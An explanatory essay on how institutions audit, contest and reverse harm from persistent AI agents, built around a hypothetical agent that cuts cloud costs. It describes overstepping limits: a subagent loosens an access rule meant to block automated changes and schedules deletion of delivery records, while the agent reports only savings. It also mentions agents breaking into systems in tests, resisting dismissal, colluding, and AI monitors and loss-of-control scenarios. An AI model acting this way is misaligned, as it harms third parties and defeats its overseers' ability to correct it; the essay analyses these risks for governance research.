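# Whether institutions can audit, contest and reverse the actions of persistent AI agents

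## Persistent AI agents and the three ways institutions check them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. It can edit files, run programs, send messages and change the settings of other systems, sometimes for hours or days, without a person approving each step. Some agents start other agents to share the work, and some set up processes that keep running after the agent has stopped. If an agent causes harm, someone has to find out what happened, respond to the people harmed and repair the damage before it spreads. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in its *Preliminary Report* that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit systems that act in the world and can cause loss with no identifiable human involved.

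### Agents, chatbots and scripts

A chatbot answers prompts, while an AI agent performs tasks independently on a user's behalf (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). A chatbot's false statement does little damage until somebody believes it and acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by deleting a file, before anyone reviews it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "action amplification" for the way a small misreading can modify data, alter permissions or trigger a workflow that nobody can reverse.

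A language model on its own only produces text, so the same model can sit inside a chatbot or an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore describes an agent as a system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that passes the model's output to tools, stores its memory and handles its passwords. E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A weak model with broad permissions can do more harm than a strong one with none, so testing the model alone reveals little about the harm a given agent could do.

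Ordinary scripts also act unattended. Foster (2026) distinguishes such processes from agents in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, where he writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His example of a process is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified condition by applying corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent composes its course of action after it receives the goal, within the limits of its permissions, tools and computing budget. An engineer can read a script to find out what it will do, but an agent's actions aren't written out in advance, so anyone who wants to know what it did depends on the records of the run.

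### The cloud-cost example

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its delivery records in the cloud, and on a Monday morning a manager tells an agent to cut the monthly cloud bill by a fifth. The wholesaler is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts, and also its deployer, the organisation that puts it to work. The two can differ, as when a travel site deploys an agent that books for a passenger. The wholesaler's agent starts three subagents, which take instructions from it rather than from a person. The first switches off idle servers. The second looks for storage to shrink, finds that automated processes are not allowed to alter the delivery records, and changes an access rule to allow it. The third schedules a job that runs at two o'clock every night, merging all deliveries more than thirty days old into monthly totals and deleting the individual entries. On Monday afternoon the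 agent reports the expected saving, and then it and the subagents stop.

The job runs for the first time that night. At six on Tuesday morning, the ordering system of a grocery chain that buys from the wholesaler makes its daily check of the wholesaler's records and uses the last ninety days of deliveries to work out how much stock the shops need. Because two thirds of the entries are missing, the system calculates a much lower demand and sends small orders to all the chain's suppliers, one of whom sells the spare goods elsewhere. By Thursday the shops are short of stock. These are propagating consequences, effects that cause further effects in other systems or organisations without any new action by the agent.

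### What outlasts the run

People call an agent "persistent" for several unrelated reasons. Zhu and Cai warn that five kinds of persistence are not interchangeable: conversation, memory, a task record, a learned skill and lasting authority. The example requires a sixth kind, the changes an agent leaves in its environment.

| What persists | In the example | Once the agent has stopped |
|---|---|---|
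| Conversation | The manager's instruction and the text the model works from | Disappears unless the firm saves it |
| Task | A list of savings found and steps completed, from which an interrupted agent could resume | Lasts if the harness stores it |
| Memory | A note that old delivery records are safe to merge | Lasts, and can steer later runs |
| Skill | A reusable routine for finding records to merge | Lasts if the harness stores it |
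| Environment | The merged records and the nightly job | Lasts, and needs no agent |
| Authority | The loosened access rule | Lasts until someone withdraws it |

Persistent agency is the capacity to keep acting or having effects over time, whether by any of these routes or through subagents that are still running. Stored memory has no effect until another run reads it, but the effect can then be considerable. Kasneci and Kasneci describe memory that becomes "silently authoritative" when a system reuses a passing remark or a planted falsehood as established knowledge. If the wholesaler's agent receives a similar instruction next month, its note about old records may lead it to repeat the same mistake.

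The changes to the environment and to authority persist even if the agent never runs again. The nightly job is now an ordinary fixed script, and switching off the agent does not stop it. The access rule gives access to every automated process in the firm, including those unrelated to costs. A firm that practised least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, would probably have withheld permission to rewrite access rules, although the manager who asked for a smaller bill might not have known that this permission existed.

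### Where the effects leave the firm's view

The wholesaler loses track of the subagents first. All three may work through the agent's own account, so the cloud provider's log lists one name for four actors, and the instructions that passed between them are lost with the conversation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a three-day workshop of thirty specialists, explains that, more generally, a supervisor may see only the final output when the events that mattered happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask, and that another company may hold the logs.

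The access rule remains visible in the firm's settings, but it is one line among many, and nobody has a reason to look there. The nightly job is also visible in the scheduler, but monitoring for crashes will not detect it, because the job does exactly what its code specifies and its status reads "completed" every morning.

From six on Tuesday, the effects are entirely outside the wholesaler. Its log records one ordinary read request, the same as on any other day. The evidence is now on the computers of the grocers and their suppliers, which the wholesaler has no right to inspect. The grocers can see that their orders have shrunk but have no way to see why.

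Collections of reported failures contain many errors that were missed in this way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 695 incidents, counts 152 in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people. Of these, 114 involved systems with lower autonomy, and the error was mostly in a finished output that looked like a correct one. In the other 38, the system carried the error forward through several steps. In one incident, NewsBreak's AI published an invented account of a Christmas Day murder, which spread online until the local police had to deny it. These counts cannot give a failure rate for agents in use, because such collections leave out errors that nobody ever noticed.

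### Audit, contestation and reversal

Audit means establishing afterwards what happened, which agent did it, on whose authority and against which rule. For the wholesaler, a complete audit would find that the third subagent wrote the job and that the second had made this possible. It would also find that the manager had authorised a saving without mentioning the deletion of records, and that the contract with the grocers promised ninety days of detail. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes the behavioural logging that an audit relies on, which captures an agent's interactions, decisions and outputs in a form that people can review. Jenkins and colleagues ask for a fuller record, which they call traceability, because an investigator also needs the data, the model version, the approvals and the circumstances in which the agent acted. They point out that this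 can bring accountability into conflict with privacy, since logs full enough to explain every action of a medical agent would hold intimate facts about patients.

Contestation lets an affected person or organisation dispute an action and obtain a binding answer. A help desk that logs the grocers' complaint and closes the ticket does not meet this definition. Because the grocers never delegated anything to the agent, they fall outside Zhu and Cai's U. Zhu and Cai hold that such parties need separate channels for notice, contestation and remedy. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) takes a similar condition from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things: criticism improves collective knowledge only where institutions provide a way to raise it and respond to the evidence. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, treats contestability as a separate test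 from controllability and authority. A firm may fully control its agent and still give its customers nobody to appeal to.

Reversal means removing an action's effects. One way is rollback, which restores a system to a recorded earlier state. Rollback requires a copy of that state and control over the system, so the wholesaler can roll back only what is in its own account: its records, its access rule and its schedule. Nobody can roll back the small orders once a supplier has sold the goods to someone else. The remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets one nobody can erase, such as a payment for lost sales or an express delivery at the wholesaler's expense. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* puts both under error remediation, which aims to restore the affected parties as well as the systems.

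After a rollback, every file matches Sunday's copy, so an engineer at the wholesaler could reasonably close the case while the grocers still bear the whole loss. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* considers a related problem in science and suggests a record that links each correction to the later work that relied on the contested finding. The wholesaler would need a similar list of who had read the faulty records and when, even to know whom to compensate.

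An institution can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the others. Suppose the wholesaler's engineers reconstruct the whole sequence by Wednesday. The grocers still can't dispute the data if their contract provides no procedure for it, and they can't get their records back if the job deleted the only detailed copies. If the contract instead named an arbitrator and made the wholesaler responsible for its records whatever altered them, the grocers could win a binding ruling even if the logs had expired and nobody could say which subagent wrote the job. They might still recover nothing if the entries were gone and the wholesaler could not pay.

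Reversal can also happen without an audit or a contest. An engineer who happens to notice the shrunken files at five on Tuesday morning may restore the entire account, including the records, rule and schedule, to its state on Sunday, an hour before the grocers' system reads anything. The restoration may also overwrite the logs that would have explained the fault, in which case the firm never learns the cause and the grocers never hear about the fault.

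### Institutional damping capacity

Institutional damping capacity is how quickly and fully institutions can detect, dispute and undo an agent's harmful effects before they grow. The term comes from mechanics. When a car wheel hits a bump, the shock absorber damps the bouncing of the spring by turning its motion into heat. For a mass m on a lightly damped spring, a bounce of initial height A₀ shrinks to A₀e^(−ct/2m) after time t, where c is the strength of the damping, so doubling c makes the bounce die away twice as fast. An institution with good logs, a working complaints procedure and daily backups is like a spring with a large c. Without these, an agent's error can still be affecting suppliers' plans weeks later.

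Institutional damping capacity is a descriptive phrase with no established measure or unit, unlike the damping coefficient c, which an engineer can measure on a test bench. The analogy is also loose because a shock absorber resists as soon as the wheel moves, whereas an institution can do nothing until the detection delay is over, the time between an action and its discovery by someone able to respond. The harm from that delay depends on how fast the effects multiply. Even the simpler parts of the idea lack agreed measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that human oversight of agents is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability.

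The nearest idea in the literature is what Kasneci and Kasneci call society's "error-correcting capacity", the mechanisms by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error. Their wider fear is that heavy use of AI will weaken these mechanisms, partly by filling the sources people rely on with machine-made text. But they also propose indicators that would suit the narrower question: the mean time to detection and recovery, the rate at which staff report near misses, and the fraction of materially wrong outputs that someone corrects before anything downstream depends on them. At the wholesaler, that fraction would be zero for Tuesday's records unless somebody intervened before six. Their article is a perspective piece, however, and they have not measured any of these indicators.

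Any adequate measure has to describe an organisation rather than a person at a screen. In an abstract that Solum (2026) posted in *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, Arthur Sidney argues that meaningful control requires a responsible person or body with the relevant information, authority over the function and practical means to intervene, and that this capacity must survive changes of system and supplier. In the example, no single party has all of these. The manager has authority over the records but doesn't know they have changed. The cloud provider holds the log but has no authority over the records, and the grocers, who will feel the damage first, have neither the information nor the authority.

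### Longer runs and the limiting case

Agents are taking on longer work. A study cited in the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* measured tasks by the time a human expert would need, and found that the length the leading systems can manage in certain kinds of software work doubles every four to seven months. At that rate agents will soon finish jobs that take human programmers days or weeks. Zhu and Cai caution that this measure, called the "time horizon", counts tasks that an agent completes only half the time, that the tasks are comparatively clean, and that the result is not how long an agent can safely be left unattended. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the effects of an agent's work last. They can outlast the work itself, as they did with the wholesaler's agent, which worked for only part of one Monday.

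Loss of control is at the far end of the scale. The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the same UN panel, defines it as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI ...". The panel adopted this definition for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which covers agents at OpenAI that broke into other systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the panel does not take that uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable. The panel adds that a failure in one company or country can spread to others, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

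The wholesaler never lost control of its agent in this sense. A stop order would have worked at any moment on Monday, and by the evening there was nothing left to stop. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes a test that fits the wholesaler's case better. Under this test, control of an operation has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission requires. The article gives the hypothetical example of a military operator who suspends a logistics system and sees the order confirmed on the screen, while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The wholesaler had from two o'clock until six on Tuesday morning to contain the damage, but nobody there knew then that the job existed.

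## Theory: when correction falls behind action

The wholesaler's failure to act in time may have been bad luck, or it may be what usually happens when agents act faster than people can check them and new damage accumulates before the institution has repaired the old. There are legal and mathematical arguments for the second explanation.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Anyone who delegates work faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does, and no set of instructions covers every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of this problem and the common law of agency to AI agents. Kolt groups the traditional remedies into incentives before the agent starts, monitoring while it works, and enforcement afterwards. He argues that all of them may fail with agents that work at great speed and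 scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

Incentives depend on self-interest. A sales manager on commission sells more because she wants the money, but an AI agent by default has no use for money, so a bonus or a fine gives it no reason to act differently. A developer could try to build in such a motive, but Kolt discusses the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with a stake in its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Incentives may also address the wrong fault, since human agents often do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it through incompetence. The wholesaler's third subagent, for example, gained nothing by deleting the delivery records and had no information that a customer relied on them. Kolt acknowledges, however, that there is limited but growing evidence of self-interested behaviour in AI systems.

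Monitoring of human agents was never complete, partly because people hire agents for skills they lack themselves. AI agents' speed and scale make monitoring more expensive, and some tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to evaluate at all. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, adds that oversight is circular because people have to check systems whose purpose is to do better than people. A firm that checked every action by hand would lose most of what it hoped to save. But Kolt also points out that AI agents can record their own activity in detail, and that developers can read an agent's intermediate reasoning and run experiments on it, which no employer can do with staff. That reasoning text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and it can run to thousands of words per action. Auditors of AI agents may therefore have better records to work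 from than auditors of employees, but much less time to read each page.

Enforcement means dismissing the agent, penalising it or damaging its reputation. Dismissal works on an AI agent, although it is costly once a business depends on the agent, and Kolt cites research on agents that might resist it. Prison and disgrace don't deter software, but they do deter the people and companies behind it, which is why Kolt turns to liability for those who develop and operate agents. His argument therefore shows that deterrence is still possible but has to work on the firm, and a fined firm can improve only if it can find out and control what its agents do.

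Subagents make each of these checks harder. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. Kolt thinks the rule might be adapted, but doubts existing law offers a full solution.

Incentives work less well when agents delegate, because an instruction loses context at each handover. The wholesaler's manager wanted a smaller bill and a healthy business, but the third subagent received only an instruction about storage. Even if a developer trained the first agent to weigh the manager's wider interests, the subagent would still work from the text it was given.

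Monitoring gets harder as the number of agents grows. If an agent starts three subagents and each of these starts three more, there are thirteen agents, and twelve instructions have passed between them. Kolt asks whether subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal. If they report only to their creator, the principal knows least about the nine agents at the bottom, which may be doing most of the work. Kolt also cites research on agents that collude with one another.

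Withdrawing the first agent's authority may leave its subagents running. The Restatement makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, which presumes that the appointing agent has money or a licence to lose. When the appointing agent is software, only a company or a person can be held responsible, and they may not have known that the subagent existed.

### Growth, review and delay in numbers

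Kolt's argument gives no quantities. Three small calculations, using invented numbers, show how much those quantities matter.

Suppose an agent makes 10 faulty changes, and each faulty change causes other systems to make 0.5 further faulty changes a day, which spread in the same way. After t days there are 10 × 1.5ᵗ faulty changes, which is 15 after one day and about 114 after six. Suppose also that the firm has a repair team that can undo 20 changes a day. If the team starts after one day, it finishes in two days. If it starts after three days, it faces about 34 changes and needs five days. If it starts after four days, it faces about 51 changes, which cause about 25 more in the next day, so it never catches up. The team can finish only if it starts when there are fewer than 40 faulty changes, because at 40 the changes spread as fast as the team can undo them.

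That result assumes that faulty changes keep spreading for ever. If each one caused 0.5 further changes in total, the number of faulty changes would level off at 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, and the same team could clear them in a day whenever it started. Both kinds of fault exist. A wrong figure in a monthly report may mislead its readers once, whereas a forecasting system that uses its own earlier output as input passes on an error every day.

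In the second calculation, agents take 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and staff can review 400. If staff pick actions at random and recognise every harmful one they see, they find four a day on average and miss 16. If the firm instead reviews every action in order, the queue grows by 1,600 a day. After five days it holds 8,000 actions, and a new action waits 20 days for review.

Ranking the actions by risk helps a great deal. If a scoring rule puts deletions, payments and permission changes at the top, and 16 of the 20 harmful actions fall within the first 400, the same staff miss only four. But an action that the rule scores as safe is never reviewed, whereas random review gave every harmful action a one-in-five chance of discovery. The wholesaler's nightly job might have been missed this way, because setting up a scheduled task is routine. The firm could keep 50 of its 400 reviews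 for a random sample of the 1,650 actions outside the top 350, which would give each of them a 3% chance of review. If the same harmful action recurred every day, it would have about a 60% chance of being reviewed at least once in thirty days.

The third calculation deals with repairs that rely on old information. Let x be the grocery chain's shortage of stock in pallets, and let the chain buy extra stock at a daily rate equal to half the shortage in its latest report. If the report is τ days old, then

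dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ), with k = 0.5 a day,

where a negative x means a surplus. The outcome depends on the product kτ, which measures how much the chain corrects before it can see the effect of its first correction.

The limits come from trying a solution of the form x = e^(λt), which requires λ = −k·e^(−λτ). A smooth decline needs a real λ = −r, which gives r·e^(−rτ) = k. The left side is largest at r = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), so a smooth decline is possible only while kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. A swing that neither grows nor shrinks needs λ = iω, and the first such solution has ω = k and ωτ = π/2. Swings therefore die out while kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow above it. The table starts from a shortage that has stood at 100 pallets for some time.

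| Age of the report | kτ | What happens to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 0.25 | Shrinks smoothly, to about 3 pallets after five days |
| 2 days | 1 | Becomes a surplus of 50 on day 4, then a shortage of about 24 near day 9, and settles |
| 4 days | 2 | Becomes a surplus of 150 on day 6, then a shortage of about 208 near day 14, and goes on growing |

With the two-day delay, the shortage is gone on day 2, but the buyer's report still shows the 100-pallet shortage from day 0, so the chain keeps buying for two more days. Engineers call this overshoot, and it can happen even when no one is careless. A team that restores records from an old list of faults can also overshoot, by reverting entries that a colleague has already corrected. In the four-day case, the chain could stop the swings by reacting less. Lowering k to 0.25 brings kτ back to 1, and the swings die out.

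However, reacting less is bad advice when the damage is spreading. If the problem grows at a rate g, the equation becomes dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t−τ). Now k must exceed g for repairs to outpace growth, and a standard result for this equation is that no value of k brings the problem under control once gτ reaches 1. Growth of 50% a day corresponds to g = 0.41, which puts the limit at a delay of about two and a half days. An institution can tolerate a longer delay if it can forecast how far the fault has spread since the last report, for instance from a list of the systems that depend on the faulty records.

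### Simulated institutions that react late

In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) asked whether delay alone can destabilize a population that would otherwise be stable. He first studied an equation for the share x of agents that break the rules. These agents gain a by breaking the rules and lose C if the institution punishes them. The probability of punishment, p, depends on the share the institution observed some time earlier. Near the point where gain and expected punishment balance, this equation reduces to the one in the third calculation, with k equal to C·x(1−x) times the steepness of p, so the same limit of π/2 applies. Beyond that limit, swings in x can't grow forever because a share can't exceed 100%, and Itkin proves that they settle into regular cycles.

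Itkin then simulated 240 agents, much simpler programs than the language-model agents in the earlier example, in six loosely connected communities for 500 steps. At each step an agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and radical behaviour brought the highest reward unless the institution punished it. The institution based its punishments on an alarm level that was 0 to 20 steps out of date. Some populations followed a fixed policy regardless of the alarm, some applied a simple threshold to the latest alarm and had no memory, and some learned from accumulated rewards and punishments. He ran each combination 50 times and counted a run as a "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at any time in the second half. "Runaway" is a strong word for this, since the average radical share in that half never exceeded 30%.

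| Delay (steps) | Fixed policy | Reactive, no memory | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents turned radical whenever the alarm was low, and by the time the punishment arrived they had been radical for several steps. Their behavior changed abruptly as the delay grew, with 90% of runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62% runaways at three. Learning agents did better because the memory of past punishment made them slower to exploit periods of low alarm. These figures are rough because each cell had only 50 runs, so a result of 66% has a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 78%.

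An abrupt institutional response can also make runaways more likely. Itkin held the delay at 15 steps, used learning agents, and varied how sharply punishment rises once the alarm passes its threshold. Runaways occurred in 16% of runs with the most gradual response and 64% with the sharpest. In this model, a regulator that ignores small problems and then cracks down hard is more likely to cause swings than one that adjusts gradually.

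These results don't fit neatly with Kolt's argument. An AI agent that doesn't respond to penalties resembles the fixed-policy population, which stayed stable but broke the rules at the same rate whatever the institution did. Deployers may resemble the reactive agents more closely than AI agents do. A firm that loosens its agents' permissions after every quiet month and tightens them after every scandal reacts to an out-of-date alarm in the same way.

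The percentages apply only within the model. At the longest delay, raising the runaway threshold from 30% to 50% lowers the share of reactive runs counted as runaways from 100% to 64%, although the order of the three populations stays the same. On a more densely connected network with no delay, 27% of the reactive runs were runaways. Itkin cites a 2012 result by Iijima for a class of delayed systems that stay stable however long the delay is, so delay doesn't always cause instability.

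Real institutions also misjudge what they see. In a companion study, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) gave each agent harmless, productive or dangerous content and let the institution see only an unreliable classifier's labels. The 1,400 runs covered every combination of seven delays and four patterns of classification error. Runaways occurred in 6% of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight, whatever the pattern of errors. Itkin measured the harm from misclassification with a score that counts missed dangers, wrongly suppressed productive agents and the cost of control. A classifier prone to false alarms raised that score by about 0.05, from 0.043 to 0.092, at every delay. He concludes that delay and error are separate problems and that solving one doesn't help with the other.

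The model's design partly explains this independence. The institution's alarm depends on what the agents do, and the classifier affects only how harshly the institution punishes certain agents. In an office that handles 400 reviews a day, false alarms take reviewers' time away from real ones, so more errors would mean longer delays. The model can't show this effect because it has no queue.

The companion study varied where errors fell. The population's average payoff stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 under all four error patterns, while the harm score more than doubled, because the score is based on the few agents that link one community to another. Whether those agents mattered more depended on how harm spread. When influence reached only direct neighbours, dangerous content on a linking agent spread no further than elsewhere. When Itkin added a contagion that passes from neighbour to neighbour,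 an agent's position could matter a great deal, and the deciding factor was its number of connections. For a firm that ranks actions by risk, this suggests counting how many other systems read a record before an agent changes it. Such a ranking would have placed changes to the wholesaler's records higher, because those records had at least one outside reader.

Models of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible and which quantities drive it, but not where real institutions stand. That depends on how many further errors a faulty change causes, how old the information is when somebody acts on it, and how strongly they respond. A step in Itkin's simulation doesn't correspond to any particular number of hours. The models also treat the institution as a single actor with a single delay, whereas at the wholesaler the engineers, the manager and the grocers would each learn of the fault at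 a different time and could each repair a different part of it.

### When the capacity to correct shrinks

The calculations also assume that the institution's ability to make repairs stays the same. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) considers what happens when people gradually lose that ability. Its model comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

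In a purchasing committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI agents replace two of the members, all ten still include a person. If an agent replaces a third member, one coalition consists entirely of agents, and it can outvote the two remaining people. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics to track such changes: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

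They describe three ways people lose influence. Fewer people may hold decision-making roles, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI systems may determine which options reach the people who decide. The last is the hardest to see from outside. If an agent shortlists three suppliers for a committee of five people, the committee has the same voting coalitions as before, but the agent has already excluded every other supplier. The end state of this process is formally defined as one where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A dictator is a coalition of this kind with one member. The definition applies to both a small clique of humans and a group of machines, so the metric for membership is needed to tell them apart.

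According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux began by asking how people would notice that they were starting to lose their agency. A gradual loss is dangerous because no single step looks catastrophic. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", or their ability to restore human decision-making if the loss accelerated. To have this ability, an organisation would need to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. The grocery chain could run a drill in which its buyers plan a day's orders without the automated system, and measure how long they take and how much they get wrong.

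Such a drill would test something that a backup doesn't, because no rollback can bring back buyers who left two years ago. The coalition metrics have a similar gap, because a person who approves everything an agent suggests still counts as a human member. This is a reason to give the benchmark more weight than the headcount. It remains a recommendation, and the model can't be used to determine how much expertise a particular firm needs to keep.

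### Corrective feedback

The strongest reason for optimism is that societies learn from failures. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls this a corrective feedback loop in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper is about AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes, a much graver danger than lost delivery records, but the same reasoning applies. If failures appear on a small scale first, developers, customers and governments can repair, restrict or withdraw the systems before anything worse happens. Carlsmith doesn't think this is guaranteed, because a problem may escalate too quickly and competition may push people to keep using systems they have reason to distrust.

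The repair team removes faulty changes one at a time, but a firm that has learned from the incident can stop faults from spreading, for example by making its systems refuse records that have suddenly lost two thirds of their entries. In the growth calculation, that could turn 0.5 further changes a day into 0.5 in total, and the sum would then stop at 20. Institutions that learn in this way needn't be fast in every case, but they do need to survive the early cases and draw the right conclusion from them. Itkin's learning agents offer weak support for this, since memory made them less prone to runaways than the reactive agents once there was a delay.

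The argument holds only if whoever can change the system learns of the failure and has a reason to care. Neither condition is met at the wholesaler, whose records show a saving while the grocers bear the loss. Kolt notes more generally that an agent that faithfully serves one user may harm third parties in ways that never affect the user. The firm would learn of the loss if it received a complaint that led to a binding decision, or a bill for damages. So corrective feedback depends partly on the institutions whose capacity is in question, and it is weakest where affected people cannot dispute what happened.

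### Automated reviewers

If agents outpace human reviewers, other agents could do the reviewing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer examines all 2,000 daily actions, catches 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The staff receive 117 flagged actions, well within their capacity of 400 reviews, and miss two harmful actions, compared with four under ranking. If the reviewer wrongly flags 25%, the staff receive 513, more than they can review, and the queue returns. The case for automated review therefore depends heavily on the rate of false alarms.

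A second AI reviewer that also misses one harmful action in ten would cut the average number missed from two to 0.2, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If both reviewers miss the same actions, adding the second would not reduce the number at all. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* predicts that shared mistakes will be a serious problem, because nominally separate agents may run on the same model and learn from the same data. It suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. It also argues that automation has an advantage, because agents can re-check accepted results continuously, which human reviewers seldom have time to do.

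Kolt calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous. They can have the same faults as the agents they watch, and if their presence leads people to rely more on agents, a failure of the monitors will do more damage. Itkin's companion study gives a small example of a monitor that learned the wrong policy. He let an automated regulator choose how strictly to treat the linking agents and rewarded it for reducing false positives and undetected dangers among them. The false-positive rate depended only on the classifier, so the reward didn't penalize strictness. The regulator settled on a similarly high level of strictness under every error pattern, including the one where most of the errors were false alarms. Running it for four times as many steps didn't change this.

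Automated review also shortens only part of the delay. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in public institutions into the time until effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time until support reaches the people affected. An AI reviewer might cut the wholesaler's detection delay from days to minutes, but somebody would still have to authorise the rollback, tell the grocers and agree on compensation. In his study of delay, Itkin tested a learning regulator limited to the same outdated information as the institution it served. Runaways fell from 32% of runs to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance with 50 runs, while milder oscillations rose from 32% to 40%.

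### Slow adoption

Institutions might also keep up because new technology spreads slowly. Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, concedes that deployment may lag well behind what the models can do. A factory has to buy the machines, certify their safety, fit them into the site, maintain them and redesign the work around them. Most of these systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use. The delay gives regulators time to write rules and firms time to learn from one another's accidents.

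Liu replies that the brake works mainly before installation. Once the machines are in place, a software update can spread an improvement or a fault to all of them faster than the institutions of any one sector can adjust. He presents this as a possibility and has little deployment data to support it. The brake is probably weaker from the start for software-only agents, because a firm that already keeps its records in the cloud has no machinery to install.

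The speed of adoption also has little effect inside a firm that already uses agents. It determines how many wholesalers will use agents next year, and so how many incidents a regulator must deal with at once. Slower adoption doesn't give a wholesaler that already has an agent more time to find a faulty job.

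## Earlier automated systems: share trading and welfare debts

Trading firms and welfare agencies handed decisions to software long before language models existed. Official inquiries into their failures show how long the institutions took to notice a fault and how much of the damage they undid. Two failures in American share trading did their damage in less than an hour. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people over several years.

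### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the result. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and resell within seconds, passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster even though few people wanted to buy. The sale took about twenty minutes. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using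 a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price into account.

By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An automatic rule at CME, the Chicago exchange where the contract trades, then stopped trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to a passage of the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010). Other programs had plenty of time to place new orders in those five seconds, though a person could hardly have made a decision.

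CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. But much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Among investors who were buying or selling to keep a position, sales exceeded purchases by about 30,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and the program alone had sold 35,000. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales.

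The pause applied only to the futures. Some firms had been buying the falling futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Many firms' automated share-trading systems had stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply. In some stocks the only remaining orders were stub quotes, offers to buy at a cent or sell at an absurdly high price, which dealers posted because they were required to quote prices and never expected anyone to accept. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from where they had been moments earlier.

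After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade more than 60% away from its price at 2:40. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, they cancelled a sale at $15 but let one at $17 stand. They already had the power to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, as FOW reported, but they chose the 60% figure after the crash. Buyers during the crash therefore couldn't know which purchases would stand, which gave them a reason to stop buying. The regulators later worked with the exchanges on more objective standards.

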